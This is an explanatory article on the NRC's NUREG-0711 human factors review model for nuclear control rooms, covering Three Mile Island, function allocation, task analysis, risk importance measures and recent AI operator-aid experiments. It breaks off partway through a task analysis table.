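# The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's human factors review model for control rooms (NUREG-0711), and what an equivalent for operators of AI systems would require

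## What the review model is and how a review runs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial nuclear reactors, and part of its safety review concerns the people who will run the plant. For that part, NRC staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, usually known by its report number, NUREG-0711. Human factors engineering (HFE) means designing equipment, procedures, training and jobs to fit what people can and cannot do. The applicant is the company that asks the NRC to approve a reactor design, a licence or a change to a plant. NUREG-0711 divides the applicant's HFE programme into twelve elements, from studying past experience to monitoring crews after start-up, and gives the staff criteria for judging each one.

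### The control room and the accident at Three Mile Island

A control room crew runs a reactor through displays, alarms and controls, mostly without seeing the machinery. Licensed operators work the controls, a shift supervisor directs them, and a shift technical adviser supplies engineering judgement. Other operators, without NRC licences, work equipment at local panels out in the plant. The crew spends much of a shift watching and testing equipment and preparing it for maintenance. When something goes wrong, automatic systems can shut the reactor down within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and the crew must work out what has happened and keep the core covered with water.

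On 28 March 1979, an indicator light misled the crew of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The light on the panel showed only whether the valve was receiving electrical power to open. When the power went off, the light went out, and the crew thought the valve had closed.

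The rest of the control room was little help. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, and nothing separated the urgent ones from the trivial. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve, read high even though the system was losing water, and the operators had been trained to avoid filling that tank completely. Their procedures did not lead them to recognise a leak with those symptoms. Following the panel and their training, they cut back the emergency cooling water that automatic systems had started. This made the accident worse, and about half the core melted.

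The NRC concluded from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other accidents that errors arising from poor control room design, procedures and training contribute significantly to nuclear accidents. It therefore counts human factors among the programmes that support "defence in depth", the use of several independent barriers against a release of radioactive material.

### From the accident to the rule

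The first remedy applied to plants that already existed or were close to operating. According to the NRC, item I.D.1 of the post-accident action plan required licensees and applicants for operating licences to review their control rooms in detail and correct the design discrepancies they found. The NRC published guidance for those reviews in *Guidelines for Control Room Design Reviews (NUREG-0700, Revision 0)* (1981).

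For new designs the Commission wrote the lessons into regulation, in a paragraph of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations cited as 10 CFR 50.34(f). Several of the items that the NRC lists there answer the accident almost fault by fault. An applicant must provide:

- direct indication in the control room of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed
- a console that displays the plant's main safety parameters and shows when the plant is approaching or exceeding its limits
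- automatic indication of which safety systems are bypassed and which are operable
- an unambiguous indication of inadequate core cooling

Item (f)(2)(iii) is much broader than the requirement for direct valve indication, which fixes one known defect. The applicant must provide, for the Commission's review, "a control room design that reflects state-of-the-art human factor principles" before committing to build the panels or revise ones already built. This requirement has to cover defects that no crew has yet encountered, but the quoted phrase alone gives designers and reviewers nothing to measure.

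Paragraph (f) appears to cover only applications from six companies that were pending in February 1982, but a further sentence requires applicants for several kinds of approval under Part 52 to meet its technically relevant portions. The most relevant approvals here are a design certification, which approves a standard reactor design without tying it to a particular site, and a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. The matching provision for design certification is 10 CFR 52.47(a)(8), which was unchanged in July 2026 in eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information*.

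### The guidance beneath the rule

Reviewers apply the rule using three guidance documents, all listed on the NRC's web page *Human Factors*. Chapter 18 of the Standard Review Plan (NUREG-0800), the staff's general manual for safety reviews, directs reviewers to examine human factors. NUREG-0711 provides the detailed criteria for the applicant's programme. NUREG-0700, which grew out of the 1981 guidelines, covers the features of the human-system interface (HSI), meaning the alarms, displays and controls through which people operate the plant.

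None of the three documents is law. According to the notice at the front of NUREG-0711, legally binding requirements appear only in statutes, regulations, licences and orders. The regulations state that compliance with the Standard Review Plan "is not a requirement", but an applicant for a light-water reactor must identify every difference between its proposal and the plan's acceptance criteria and explain how its alternative satisfies the underlying regulation.

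NUREG-0711 also defines the rule's key phrase, "state-of-the-art" principles, as those that human factors practitioners accept when the applicant prepares the plan or product. A principle counts as accepted if it appears in a peer-reviewed standard or guidance document, or if scientific research or industrial practice justifies it. The rule's requirements therefore change as accepted principles change, without any amendment to the rule.

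NUREG-0711 prescribes a process and the evidence that the applicant followed it. It contains no model control room, and two applicants could satisfy it with very different designs. This approach arose because the first applications for design certification did not include a detailed design, so reviewers had no finished control room to inspect. The NRC gave that as one reason for the 1994 edition, and added that many significant human factors problems arise early in the design process.

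NUREG-0711 is written for reviewers, so it has limits as a manual for designers. Boring and Joe (2014), in an Idaho National Laboratory report on control room modernisation, advise utilities to follow its phases carefully but note that it gives no nuanced account of many steps a utility might take. Applicants can learn from it what the staff will look for, but they have to find much of the method elsewhere, starting with the bibliography at the end of each element.

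### Editions and pending changes

The first edition, NRC's *Human factors engineering program review model* (1994), had ten elements. Revision 1, published in May 2002, added design implementation and human performance monitoring. Revision 2, published in 2004, made changes in response to public comments. Revision 3, published in November 2012, incorporated lessons from several design certification reviews, improved the treatment of modern automation, and widened the element on human reliability analysis to cover every human action that safety analyses rely on. No fourth revision has appeared. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* page lists only Revisions 0 to 3, and the January 2026 edition of NUREG-0700 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) still names Revision 3 as the source of the detailed review procedures.

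The regulations above it are less settled. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad rewrite of reactor licensing. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the package contains 17 measures and affects eight parts of Title 10, including Parts 50 and 52. The final rule is expected on 26 February 2027 and a second rule, on licensing and oversight, on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The same timeline shows that Part 53, a separate licensing framework, became final on 30 March 2026. Anyone preparing an application under Part 50 or Part 52 should check the wording of 50.34(f)(2)(iii) against the final text.

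### The twelve elements

The elements fall into four groups, which follow the stages of a design's life. The NRC staff does its detailed review of procedures and training under Chapter 13 of the Standard Review Plan, and reviews the other elements under Chapter 18.

| Group | Element | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | HFE programme management | A qualified team with authority, a plan and a system for tracking issues |
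| | Operating experience review | The human factors problems of earlier designs, and how the new design avoids them |
| | Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | The functions that safety requires, and the division of each between people and automation |
| | Task analysis | What people must do, and the alarms, information, controls and support each task needs |
| | Staffing and qualifications | How many people the work needs, and with what qualifications |
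| | Treatment of important human actions | Which human actions matter most to safety, and how the design guards against errors in them |
| Design | Human-system interface design | Alarms, displays and controls that follow from the functions and tasks |
| | Procedure development | Accurate, comprehensive and usable procedures |
| | Training programme development | A systematic method for giving staff the knowledge and skills their jobs need |
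| Verification and validation | Human factors verification and validation | An interface that supports the tasks and conforms to guidelines, and a complete design that crews can operate safely |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation | A finished plant that matches the tested design |
| | Human performance monitoring | Continued evidence, over the years, that the test conclusions still hold |

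The order reflects what the NRC calls a top-down approach. Designers start from the plant's goals and define the functions needed to achieve them. They allocate each function to people, automation or both, and break the human share into tasks. For every task, they work out which alarms, information, controls and other support a person needs. They then arrange the tasks into jobs, assign the jobs to staff positions, and check that the workload of each position is acceptable. The detailed design of displays, procedures and training begins only after these steps.

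The stuck relief valve shows why the approach is useful. The plant goal is to prevent a release of radioactive material, and one function that serves it is keeping enough water around the core. One human task under that function is to notice that a relief valve has failed to close and to shut the backup valve in the same line. To do that, a person needs to know whether the relief valve is actually open or closed. A designer who starts from the task will therefore ask for a position sensor, while one who starts from the available wiring may well install a light that shows the electrical command sent to the valve. The same reasoning lets a reviewer check which task any display serves and where the information for any task appears.

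### Plans, results and unfinished work

For most elements, the staff review an implementation plan, a results summary report, or both. The implementation plan describes the applicant's method for an element, and the staff review it before the applicant does the work. The results summary report gives the findings once the work is complete. Reviewing the method early helps both sides because a flawed method is far easier to correct than a finished analysis or control room.

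The staff apply three tests to an implementation plan:

- **Complete.** The plan describes the scope, the inputs, the analyses, the outputs and the documentation.
- **Detailed.** The plan gives the method step by step, so that the applicant's own staff can follow it reliably and knowledgeable engineers who use it will obtain consistent results.
- **Verifiable.** The plan describes the products that the work will yield, and reviewers can evaluate the final results against the criteria of NUREG-0711.

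The second test does the most to rule out vague promises. A plan to "interview operators as appropriate" would fail it, because two engineers could follow that instruction and collect entirely different material. A plan that named the plants, the number and type of operators, the questions and the method of sorting the answers might pass. The applicant has to describe how it will meet each criterion, unless the criterion only sets the scope of an analysis, in which case it can simply commit to meeting it.

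The results summary report must then give enough detail to show the staff that the results came from the approved method. If the applicant did the work before its method was reviewed, the report must also describe the method. For operating experience, for example, the staff expect the report to name the earlier plants and the sources consulted, give the interview findings, and list the issues the new design resolves and those still open. Because the report is a summary, reviewers may also audit the underlying records at the applicant's offices.

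Design certification complicates this sequence because an applicant may not have finished its control room, let alone tested crews in it, when the NRC makes its decision. Under 10 CFR 52.47, the application must still let the Commission reach "a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design" before it grants the certificate. NUREG-0711 therefore lets the staff base their safety finding on implementation plans when results are not available. The applicant must attach to each plan inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), which commit whoever builds the plant to completing the work as planned. The regulation requires ITAAC for the certified design as a whole. If the builder performs the inspections, tests and analyses and meets the criteria, the NRC has reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to the certificate and to the law.

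The NRC's published sample entry for human factors shows how such a commitment reads. The design commitment is that the control room incorporates human factors principles that minimise the potential for operator error. The test is an integrated system validation, in which crews run the complete design, usually in a full simulator, according to the implementation plan for verification and validation. The acceptance criterion is that a validation report exists and concludes that each test scenario met its criteria, at the first attempt or after the applicant fixed the failures.

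This arrangement lets a design proceed without fixing its screens years before anyone builds them. It also makes the review depend heavily on the validation plan, because the sample criterion sets no number for crew performance. The plan's scenarios and pass marks determine how strict the criterion is, and easy scenarios would make it easy to pass. Reviewers therefore have to be confident, before certification, that design staff will carry out the method reliably and that its results will meet the criteria. If the certified design documents designate the plan "Tier 2*", the applicant needs the NRC's prior approval for any change to it, so the approval gives the method legal force even though the guidance it answers is non-binding.

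A review of a new plant will probably use all twelve elements, and a review of a change to an existing control room only some of them. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) gives the staff newer guidance on adjusting the scope of a review in this way.

### Managing the programme

The first element concerns the organisation that will do the work. For this element the applicant produces a programme management plan but no results summary report. The applicant begins with goals in "human-centred" terms: people can complete their tasks within the time and performance criteria, they understand the state of the plant, their workload is neither too high nor too low, and the interface helps them to avoid errors and to detect and recover from their own. These goals later become a basis for tests.

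The applicant must also declare its assumptions and constraints. If management decided on a certain crew size or on touch screens before any analysis began, the plan has to identify that decision as an input to the programme, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a commercial decision for a finding of the analysis. The programme should run at least from the start of design to the end of the initial start-up tests. It covers the main control room, the remote shutdown facility, the two centres that support the crew in an emergency, and the local control stations. The applicant may justify lighter treatment for the emergency centres and the local control stations.

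NUREG-0711 uses "HFE team" for whoever has primary responsibility for human factors engineering (HFE), which need not be a single department with that name. An appendix lists the expertise the team must include, such as HFE, plant operations, instrumentation and control, procedure writing and training. The applicant describes the members' jobs and assignments, shows where the team sits in the engineering organisation, and names a lead unit if several share the work. The team writes the HFE plans, oversees design and testing, recommends solutions to problems, and verifies that the engineers have carried out its recommendations. The applicant also includes HFE requirements in every relevant subcontract and periodically checks that subcontractors comply.

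The criteria give the human factors team authority to control the further processing, delivery, installation or use of an HFE product until any deficiency in it is resolved. If the team finds a serious fault in a display, for example, it must be able to stop the installation, even when the project is behind schedule. A reviewer can check this on paper by following the reporting lines. A team that reports only to the manager whose deadline it threatens has no real authority, because that manager can overrule it.

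Changes to an existing plant bring further requirements. The transition can place different demands on operators than either the old or the new configuration does, so the applicant plans the installation to limit disruption and trains staff before the new design goes into service. The applicant must also preserve defence in depth and not rely too heavily on programmatic measures, such as procedures and training, to make up for weaknesses in the plant's design.

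Finally, the applicant needs a system for tracking issues that it cannot settle at once. The system covers problems already known to the industry, problems that arise during design and evaluation, and human engineering discrepancies, which are recorded departures from a guideline, a task need or a performance requirement. The applicant can use an existing system, such as a plant's corrective action programme. It sets criteria for entering an issue, assigns responsibility for logging, tracking and resolving it, and keeps it open until the potential harm to human performance has fallen to an acceptable level. The applicant must justify in writing any decision to take no action, and record each resolution in enough detail for an outsider to understand it. NRC staff can then trace a problem from an earlier plant to the change in the new design that was meant to remove it.

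## Learning from earlier designs and dividing the work between people and automation

The operating experience review comes before the other analyses. In it, the applicant finds out what made work hard for people in earlier designs, and what helped them, before settling the new one. The earlier designs are the plants, systems, interfaces and ways of operating that a new plant builds on or, for a change to an existing plant, the systems that the change will alter.

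Federal regulation 10 CFR 50.34(f)(3)(i) requires an applicant to have administrative procedures for evaluating operating, design and construction experience, and for passing important lessons in good time to the people who design and build the plant. Under the NRC's human factors criteria, the applicant also analyses each issue for sources of human error and looks for features that supported good performance, because a new design can easily drop a useful feature whose value nobody wrote down.

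### Where the experience comes from

NUREG-0711 lists five sources, starting with predecessor plants. The applicant identifies each predecessor and explains how it relates to the new design. If there are several, the applicant also defines the relevance of each. The applicant then shows how it found the human factors problems in those plants, how the new design avoids them, and how the new design keeps the plants' good features. Predecessors can come from outside the nuclear industry.

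Next come the issues that the industry already recognises. Higgins and Nasta compiled these in a 1996 report, NUREG/CR-6400, from six kinds of material:

- unresolved and generic safety issues
- issues arising from Three Mile Island
- NRC generic letters and information notices
- the NRC's NUREG-1275 series of operating experience reports
- experience of low-power and shutdown operation
- event reports from operating plants

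The applicant must address the issues in that report and review everything published in the same categories since, which for an application made in 2026 means thirty years of material.

The applicant also gathers experience with the interface technology it proposes to use, such as computerised procedures or advanced automation. Studying predecessor plants may not provide this experience, because a reactor based directly on one that has run for decades may have control-room screens and software that no plant of that type has used.

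The fourth source is interviews with plant personnel, which can reveal difficulties that were never formally reported. The interviews cover at least normal operations such as start-up and shutdown; failures of sensors, automation and communications; the loss of displays; disturbances such as a turbine trip; accidents such as a broken steam line; and shutting the reactor down from outside the control room. The interviewers also ask about the design: alarms, displays, controls, automation, job aids, procedures, training, staffing and communication with other people on and off the site.

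The last source is the record of important human actions in earlier plants, meaning those that the risk analysis ranks as significant or that the accident analysis relies on. For each action, the applicant identifies the scenarios that require it and states whether crews ever had to perform it and whether they succeeded. If they succeeded, the applicant identifies the parts of the design that helped. If they made errors, the applicant works out what needs to improve. The applicant also determines whether the action is still important in the new design. Where the new plant relies on different actions, the applicant states whether anyone has experience performing them.

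### Carrying a finding into the design

A finding from this review should change later work. Suppose operators at a predecessor plant tell interviewers that they had to control the water level in the steam generators by hand at low power, and often overshot the target. In function allocation, designers then have a reason to consider automating level control at low power. In task analysis, they need to study level control closely as a known problem, including the new task of noticing that the automatic controller has failed. If manual control fully occupied one operator, the staffing analysis has to account for that.

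The interface designers then work on the same finding, perhaps by adding a display that shows where the level is heading. When crews test the complete design, the test team can include a low-power scenario in which the controller fails, and can measure how far the level strays. The result shows whether the design has resolved the original complaint, and the issue stays open in the tracking system until then.

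The findings also help determine how much later analysis is needed. The NRC lets an applicant scale its function analysis to how much the plant's functions differ from those of its predecessors and how much trouble those functions caused there, so a familiar function with no history of problems can receive a lighter analysis.

NUREG-0711 still requires the review for designs with no close predecessor, because even an innovative plant contains some systems and interfaces that resemble existing ones or evolved from them. The applicant therefore compares the design part by part, and may use one plant as the predecessor for the cooling system and another for the alarm displays. If the design uses a technology that none of its predecessors had, the applicant looks for other facilities that already use it. O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012) report in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model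 (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* that the third revision updated the guidance on predecessors to deal with small modular reactors, which are smaller units that a manufacturer can build largely in a factory.

Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, suggest in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* looking to aviation for how pilots work with automation, to shipping and offshore energy for remote monitoring centres, and to space operations for crews who rarely need to intervene but must be ready to do so when the stakes are high. Such comparisons can show what kinds of error to expect, but not how often a reactor crew would make them. An applicant that relies on them therefore has more to establish through its own analysis and testing. The task analysis criteria reflect this by including tasks that are new or that people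 will perform very differently.

### From the safety goal down to a valve

After learning from earlier designs, the applicant defines what the new plant has to do (functional requirements analysis) and decides who or what will do it (function allocation).

The analysis starts from two goals, protecting the public and generating power. High-level safety functions, such as "remove heat from the reactor", come under the safety goal. Designers can describe these functions without naming any equipment or saying whether a person or a machine will act, which leaves both choices open until they have analysed the need.

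The NRC illustrates the descent from goal to equipment with one slice through a plant:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Ensure safety |
| High-level function | Reactor heat removal |
| Process | Feed and bleed |
| System | Pressure relief system |
| Component | Power-operated relief valve |

Feed and bleed cools the core when the normal route through the steam generators is unavailable. Pumps feed cool water into the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve lets hot water and steam out. The valve at the bottom of the table is the kind that stuck open at Three Mile Island, but in feed and bleed the crew wants it open. So the crew cannot tell from a display of the valve's position alone whether that position is right, because that depends on which function the valve is serving at the time.

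The table follows one branch, but a full analysis covers every high-level function and lists the combinations of systems that could achieve it, which the NRC calls success paths. The applicant breaks each function down into specific requirements for equipment, software or human actions. The applicant also compares the hierarchy with that of the predecessor plants and gives the technical reason for any change in a high-level function.

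For each high-level function, the applicant specifies six things. Here they are applied, in simplified form, to removing heat by feed and bleed:

| What to specify | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the function | Carry heat away so that the fuel does not overheat |
| Conditions showing that the plant needs it | The coolant is heating up and the steam generators have no feedwater |
| Parameters showing that it is available | The pumps have power and their supply tank is full |
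| Parameters showing that it is operating | Water is flowing into the cooling system |
| Parameters showing that it is achieving its purpose | The temperature at the core is falling |
| Parameters showing that it can or should stop | The temperature is low and steady, and another means of cooling is working |

"High" or "low" is precise enough at this stage. The entries for available, operating and achieving its purpose are separate because a function can pass one and fail the next. Pumps can run and water can flow while the core continues to heat up, and a crew that sees only the flow reading would think the cooling was working. The last entry guards against stopping too early, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

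### Choosing a level of automation

NUREG-0711 describes five levels of automation. For feed and bleed, they might look like this:

- **Manual control:** operators start the pumps and open the valve.
- **Shared operation:** the pumps start automatically, and operators open the valve.
- **Operation by consent:** operators direct the automation to begin, and it runs the sequence while they supervise it closely.
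- **Operation by exception:** the automation begins and runs the sequence by itself, except in situations defined in advance that call for manual action.
- **Fully automatic:** the automation carries out the whole sequence without operators. This level also includes passive processes that control themselves, such as cooling by the natural circulation of water.

Under operation by consent, an inattentive operator delays the action, but under operation by exception the action goes ahead, and the danger is that the operator fails to notice one of the situations that require manual control.

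The applicant must give a technical basis for every allocation. The NRC accepts automation where a function requires a very fast response, many repetitions of an action, or very precise control. For example, if a pump stops and action must follow within seconds, operators are unlikely to recognise the failure and respond in time. People should keep a function if it needs human knowledge and judgement, helps them stay aware of the plant's condition in case they have to take over, or prevents boredom. Good results with a predecessor design support keeping its allocation, and problems support changing it.

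Other acceptable factors include regulatory requirements, technical feasibility and cost. The guidance allows an applicant to base an allocation on any one factor or a combination, so an applicant could in principle cite cost alone. But a later criterion also requires the applicant to verify that the overall allocation uses human strengths and avoids human limitations. If cost is the only reason given for an allocation, the reviewer should therefore ask how it meets that criterion.

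Automating a function usually leaves people with part of it. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by NRC staff discussed below, gives the example of a ruptured tube in a steam generator. The reactor will probably shut down automatically, but if it does not, an operator must shut it down. An allocation table might list that shutdown as "automatic", even though someone still has to check whether it happened and act if it did not.

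Criterion 6 of the function allocation chapter requires the applicant to consider both the functions for which people have primary responsibility and their responsibility to monitor automatic functions, detect faults in them and assume manual control. These monitoring and backup duties count as human functions because the later analyses start from the functions allocated to people. If the allocation omitted them, the task analysis would not cover them, and designers would have no stated reason to provide a display that reveals the failure or training in how to respond to it.

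Criterion 7 requires the applicant to describe the overall role of personnel by adding up everything allocated to them. Allocations that are reasonable separately may be unreasonable together. An operator could plausibly watch any one of six automatic systems, but a single electrical fault might disturb all six at once. For changes to existing plants, the applicant also examines how new duties affect existing ones. For example, new automation can bring several systems under one controller, which changes how a crew diagnoses a malfunction.

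### The dispute over lists of strengths

The idea of allocating work by comparing people with machines goes back to the Fitts list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951. The list set out what each does better. The NRC staff review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), notes that the main technical basis for NUREG-0711's allocation guidance is a 1983 report, and asks whether assumptions from that era still hold.

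The main objection to such lists is that they treat the rest of the work as unchanged when a task moves from a person to a machine. Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, and Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, argued that automation changes the human's job. An operator who no longer controls the water level has to watch the controller that does, understand what it is doing, and take over when it fails, with less recent practice and often when the plant is already in trouble. On this view, a designer who automates a task because people do it badly may create a monitoring task that they also do badly.

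Morrow and Hughes Green describe the same pattern in nuclear operations, where automation can produce long periods of low engagement followed by sudden peaks in mental demand. They write that this already happens in current plants, and they expect it to be more pronounced in advanced reactors. They add that operators can lose skills they seldom use, and can trust automation too much or too little. Their article is an expert account without measurements, but both authors work on the research behind the NRC's guidance, so the agency's own specialists take the objection seriously.

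Criteria 6 and 7 partly address this. Criterion 6 counts monitoring the automation and taking over from it as human work, which a simple comparison of human and machine strengths would leave out. Under criterion 7, the applicant must look at the resulting job as a whole. The reasons for keeping a function with people also help, since they include staying aware of the plant and avoiding boredom, neither of which depends on whether a machine could perform the function better.

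But the criteria do not specify how much monitoring one person can sustain, or how long a crew can go without practising a manual action before it becomes unreliable. An applicant could meet criterion 6 by writing "the operator monitors the system" beside every automatic function. The applicant checks whether people can do this monitoring only later, when it analyses the tasks and tests crews on them. A reviewer can ask for some of the evidence earlier. For each automatic function, the applicant should be able to explain how the crew would know it had failed, how much time they would have to respond, and how they would stay in practice at the manual action.

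Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation, for example by taking over routine tasks when an operator is overloaded and handing them back when the workload falls. The NRC staff review found broad support for this idea. The reviewers screened 8,729 sources and kept 123, of which 111 discussed ways to keep people involved. All 111 favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it in advance, and most supported human control of the change. However, this is a count of papers that take a position, drawn from fields as different as aviation and robotic assembly, so a reactor designer cannot use it to estimate how much a control room crew would gain. The reviewers also left out research on driving, where shared control between people and automation is a common subject.

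NUREG-0711 fits adaptive automation poorly because its allocation criteria are written for functions with a single level of automation. According to the review, an earlier evaluation found the NRC's guidance sufficient on monitoring and failure detection but insufficient on how designers configure adaptive systems, what triggers a change of level, and how the operator's role then shifts. A designer can apply the current criteria to each level separately, but there are no detailed criteria for the handover between levels, when confusion over who is in control is most likely.

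### AI aids for reactor crews

Recent experiments with AI and related software in control rooms raise the same questions. Overlapping teams of researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ran two of these experiments on simulators of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor.

*AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents software that carries out written procedures by clicking through the control room screens. It uses a map of the interface that records where each item is and which screens lead to it. Six graduate students worked through five procedures with 29 steps in total, and in each step they checked whether a plant reading had a certain value. The fastest student earned a reward, which put the group under time pressure. The software was faster than the students in every scenario, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

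The result shows that software can find a reading faster than a student in a hurry. It compares people working alone with software working alone, so it does not show how a crew would perform with the software's help. The steps also involved only looking up values, not diagnosing a fault or deciding what to do.

The students made two errors on one step, and the researchers used that step to demonstrate a method of estimating the probability of human error. The method gave 0.0082, or about one error in 120 attempts. If each of the six students tried the step once, the observed rate was one in three. This comparison does not confirm the estimate, but it is not a fair test of the method either, because the researchers chose the step because errors had occurred on it, and the time pressure was artificial.

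The same group's more ambitious system, *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), is meant to support operators while limiting what the AI may do. One part maps the written procedure onto the screens. A second simulates the operator's thinking to predict how long the work will take and where confusion may arise. A third uses a large language model to estimate the chance of human error in the current conditions. The fourth, a "safety gate", combines the estimates. When the risk is low, the system may help with minor navigation between screens. When it is high, the system can only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the action before it is carried out.

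The evidence for NuHF-Claw is thin. The paper describes a simulated reactor shutdown with three graduate students, two master's and one doctoral, but later refers to six participants. It reports about three hours of data, although three sessions of 20 to 40 minutes each would produce at most two hours. The researchers estimated the workload of three operator roles at 55.83, 33.33 and 36.67 on a combined scale, and report that the participants' questionnaires supported these estimates. They also report that predicted task times closely matched the recorded cursor movements. These results concern how well the system predicts human behaviour. The study does not compare performance with and without the aid, so it gives no evidence that the aid makes operators safer.

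The objection about automation also applies to the safety gate, which requires human approval when it detects that the operator is overloaded or likely to make an error. The operator must then evaluate a machine's suggestion when, by the system's own estimate, they are least able to do so. In NUREG-0711's terms, this is operation by consent, and under criterion 6 evaluating the suggestion would be a human task that needs its own time, information and training. The researchers also report that the error estimate takes up to 150 seconds, which is too long for any action that a crew must complete within a minute or two.

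The NRC's general position on AI sets no specific criteria for control rooms. In October 2024, the agency published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found the framework generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though clarification or more guidance might help in some areas. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the gaps in the regulatory guides include training and human factors engineering. Many of the agency's current statements on AI use the term "super intelligence", which is replacing "artificial intelligence" in its communications following an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

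More specific guidance is in preparation. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists a report on the human factors of autonomous reactor operation, dated 1 May 2026, and another on function allocation that will recommend guidance. The function allocation report had no publication date as of 27 August.

Until the guidance changes, an applicant that wants to give its crews an AI aid can work from the existing criteria. The operating experience review covers computerised support systems, so the applicant would have to report what happened to people who used similar aids elsewhere. In function allocation, the applicant would state the aid's level of automation for each function and why it chose that level. Its list of the crew's functions would also include checking the aid's output, noticing its errors and working without it.

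## Analysing tasks and finding the human actions that safety depends on

Once the applicant has decided which functions people will perform, it has to determine what tasks those functions involve and which actions matter most to safety. NUREG-0711 covers these in two elements, task analysis and the treatment of important human actions. The list of important actions shows the applicant which tasks to study most closely, and the task studies in turn help the risk analysts estimate how often people will fail. The NRC therefore wants a first version of the risk analysis early in the design, updates as the design develops, and a final list of important actions when the plant and its interface are complete.

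### Two routes to the list

The first route is the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that estimates how often combinations of failures, including human errors, lead to an accident. Analysts start with an initiating event, such as the loss of a pump, and use a branching diagram called an event tree to trace what could follow. At each branch, a system or a crew succeeds or fails. Each path through the tree is called a sequence, and some sequences end in damage to the reactor core.

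Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of the PRA that deals with human failures. Under the NRC's guide to good practice, analysts identify the possible failures, screen out those the model does not need, define the rest precisely, and estimate a probability for each. HRA covers errors before the initiating event, such as maintenance staff leaving a valve in the wrong position, as well as errors in the crew's response.

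The second route is deterministic, meaning it doesn't use probabilities. To obtain a licence, an applicant must analyse a prescribed set of disturbances and accidents and show that the plant copes with them. If one of those analyses relies on an operator action, that action is "credited" and goes on the list. A separate analysis covers digital control systems, because a single fault could disable several of them at once. If the applicant relies on an operator to respond to such a fault, that action goes on the list too.

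The PRA may rank a credited action as unimportant, perhaps because the accident is very rare, but the NRC still treats it as important because the safety case depends on it. The PRA does cover combinations of failures that the prescribed accidents leave out.

NRC risk analysts judge the method for finding risk-important human actions, and human factors staff check that the actions in the design programme match those in Chapter 19 of the application, where the PRA results appear. NUREG-0711 warns reviewers that applicants sometimes spread these actions over several tables in that chapter, which has delayed reviews. An applicant can avoid the delay by supplying one table that lists each action, its source and where each later element (function allocation, task analysis, interface design, procedures and training) deals with it.

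### Measuring how much an action matters

Analysts commonly use two measures of importance. Both are easiest to see with a small example, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater once in ten years, and the backup supply then fails 2 times in 10,000. The steam generators lose all feedwater 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, and the crew must cool the core by feed and bleed. If the crew fails to start it in time 1 time in 100, this sequence damages the core 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ times a year. All the plant's other sequences add 8.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the total core damage frequency is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or once in a million years.

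**Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the total that comes from sequences containing the failure:

2.0 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.2

If the crew never failed at this action, the core damage frequency would fall by 20%.

**Risk achievement worth** is the factor by which the total would rise if the action always failed. The feed-and-bleed sequence would then contribute the full 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the other sequences would stay the same:

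(2.0 × 10⁻⁵ + 8.0 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ = 20.8

An action with a high Fussell-Vesely value is worth making more reliable, while one with a high risk achievement worth must stay at least as reliable as it is now, even if crews rarely fail at it.

NUREG-0711 sets no cut-off for either measure. US practice commonly counts an item as significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, uses these values in NEI 00-04, a guideline for ranking equipment that NUREG-0711 lists in its bibliography on important human actions. The feed-and-bleed action is well above both values. An applicant that uses these values for human actions should explain why they suit its plant, because both measures are relative to the plant's total risk. In this example, an action reaches the 0.005 cut-off if it contributes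 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or once in 200 million years. A plant with a higher total risk could leave an equally dangerous action off its list.

### Breaking the work into tasks

A task, in NUREG-0711, is a group of related activities with a common objective. The applicant must analyse every important human action, and must also choose other tasks from the full range of plant conditions, from start-up to severe accidents. The selection has to cover:

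- tasks that did not make the list but would do harm if someone performed them wrongly
- tasks that are new, or that people will perform very differently from before
- the monitoring and backup duties that function allocation left with people, and the use of automated aids such as computer-based procedures
- tasks that leave little time or impose a high workload, including paperwork that distracts people from watching the plant
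- maintenance, tests, inspections and routine checks that matter to safety
- tasks that could injure the people doing them

The applicant describes how it chose the tasks, then writes a detailed account of what people do in each. NUREG-0711 lists ten topics to consider in the account.

The example is again the task of starting feed and bleed. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, describes this task in a simulated plant with three steam generators. Under the procedure, the crew starts feed and bleed when the water level in two of the three falls below 12%, or when reactor pressure rises because the steam generators no longer remove enough heat. The table applies the ten topics to this task. Some entries come from the study, and the rest are illustrative.

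| Topic | Starting feed and bleed |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Alarms showing the loss of feedwater |
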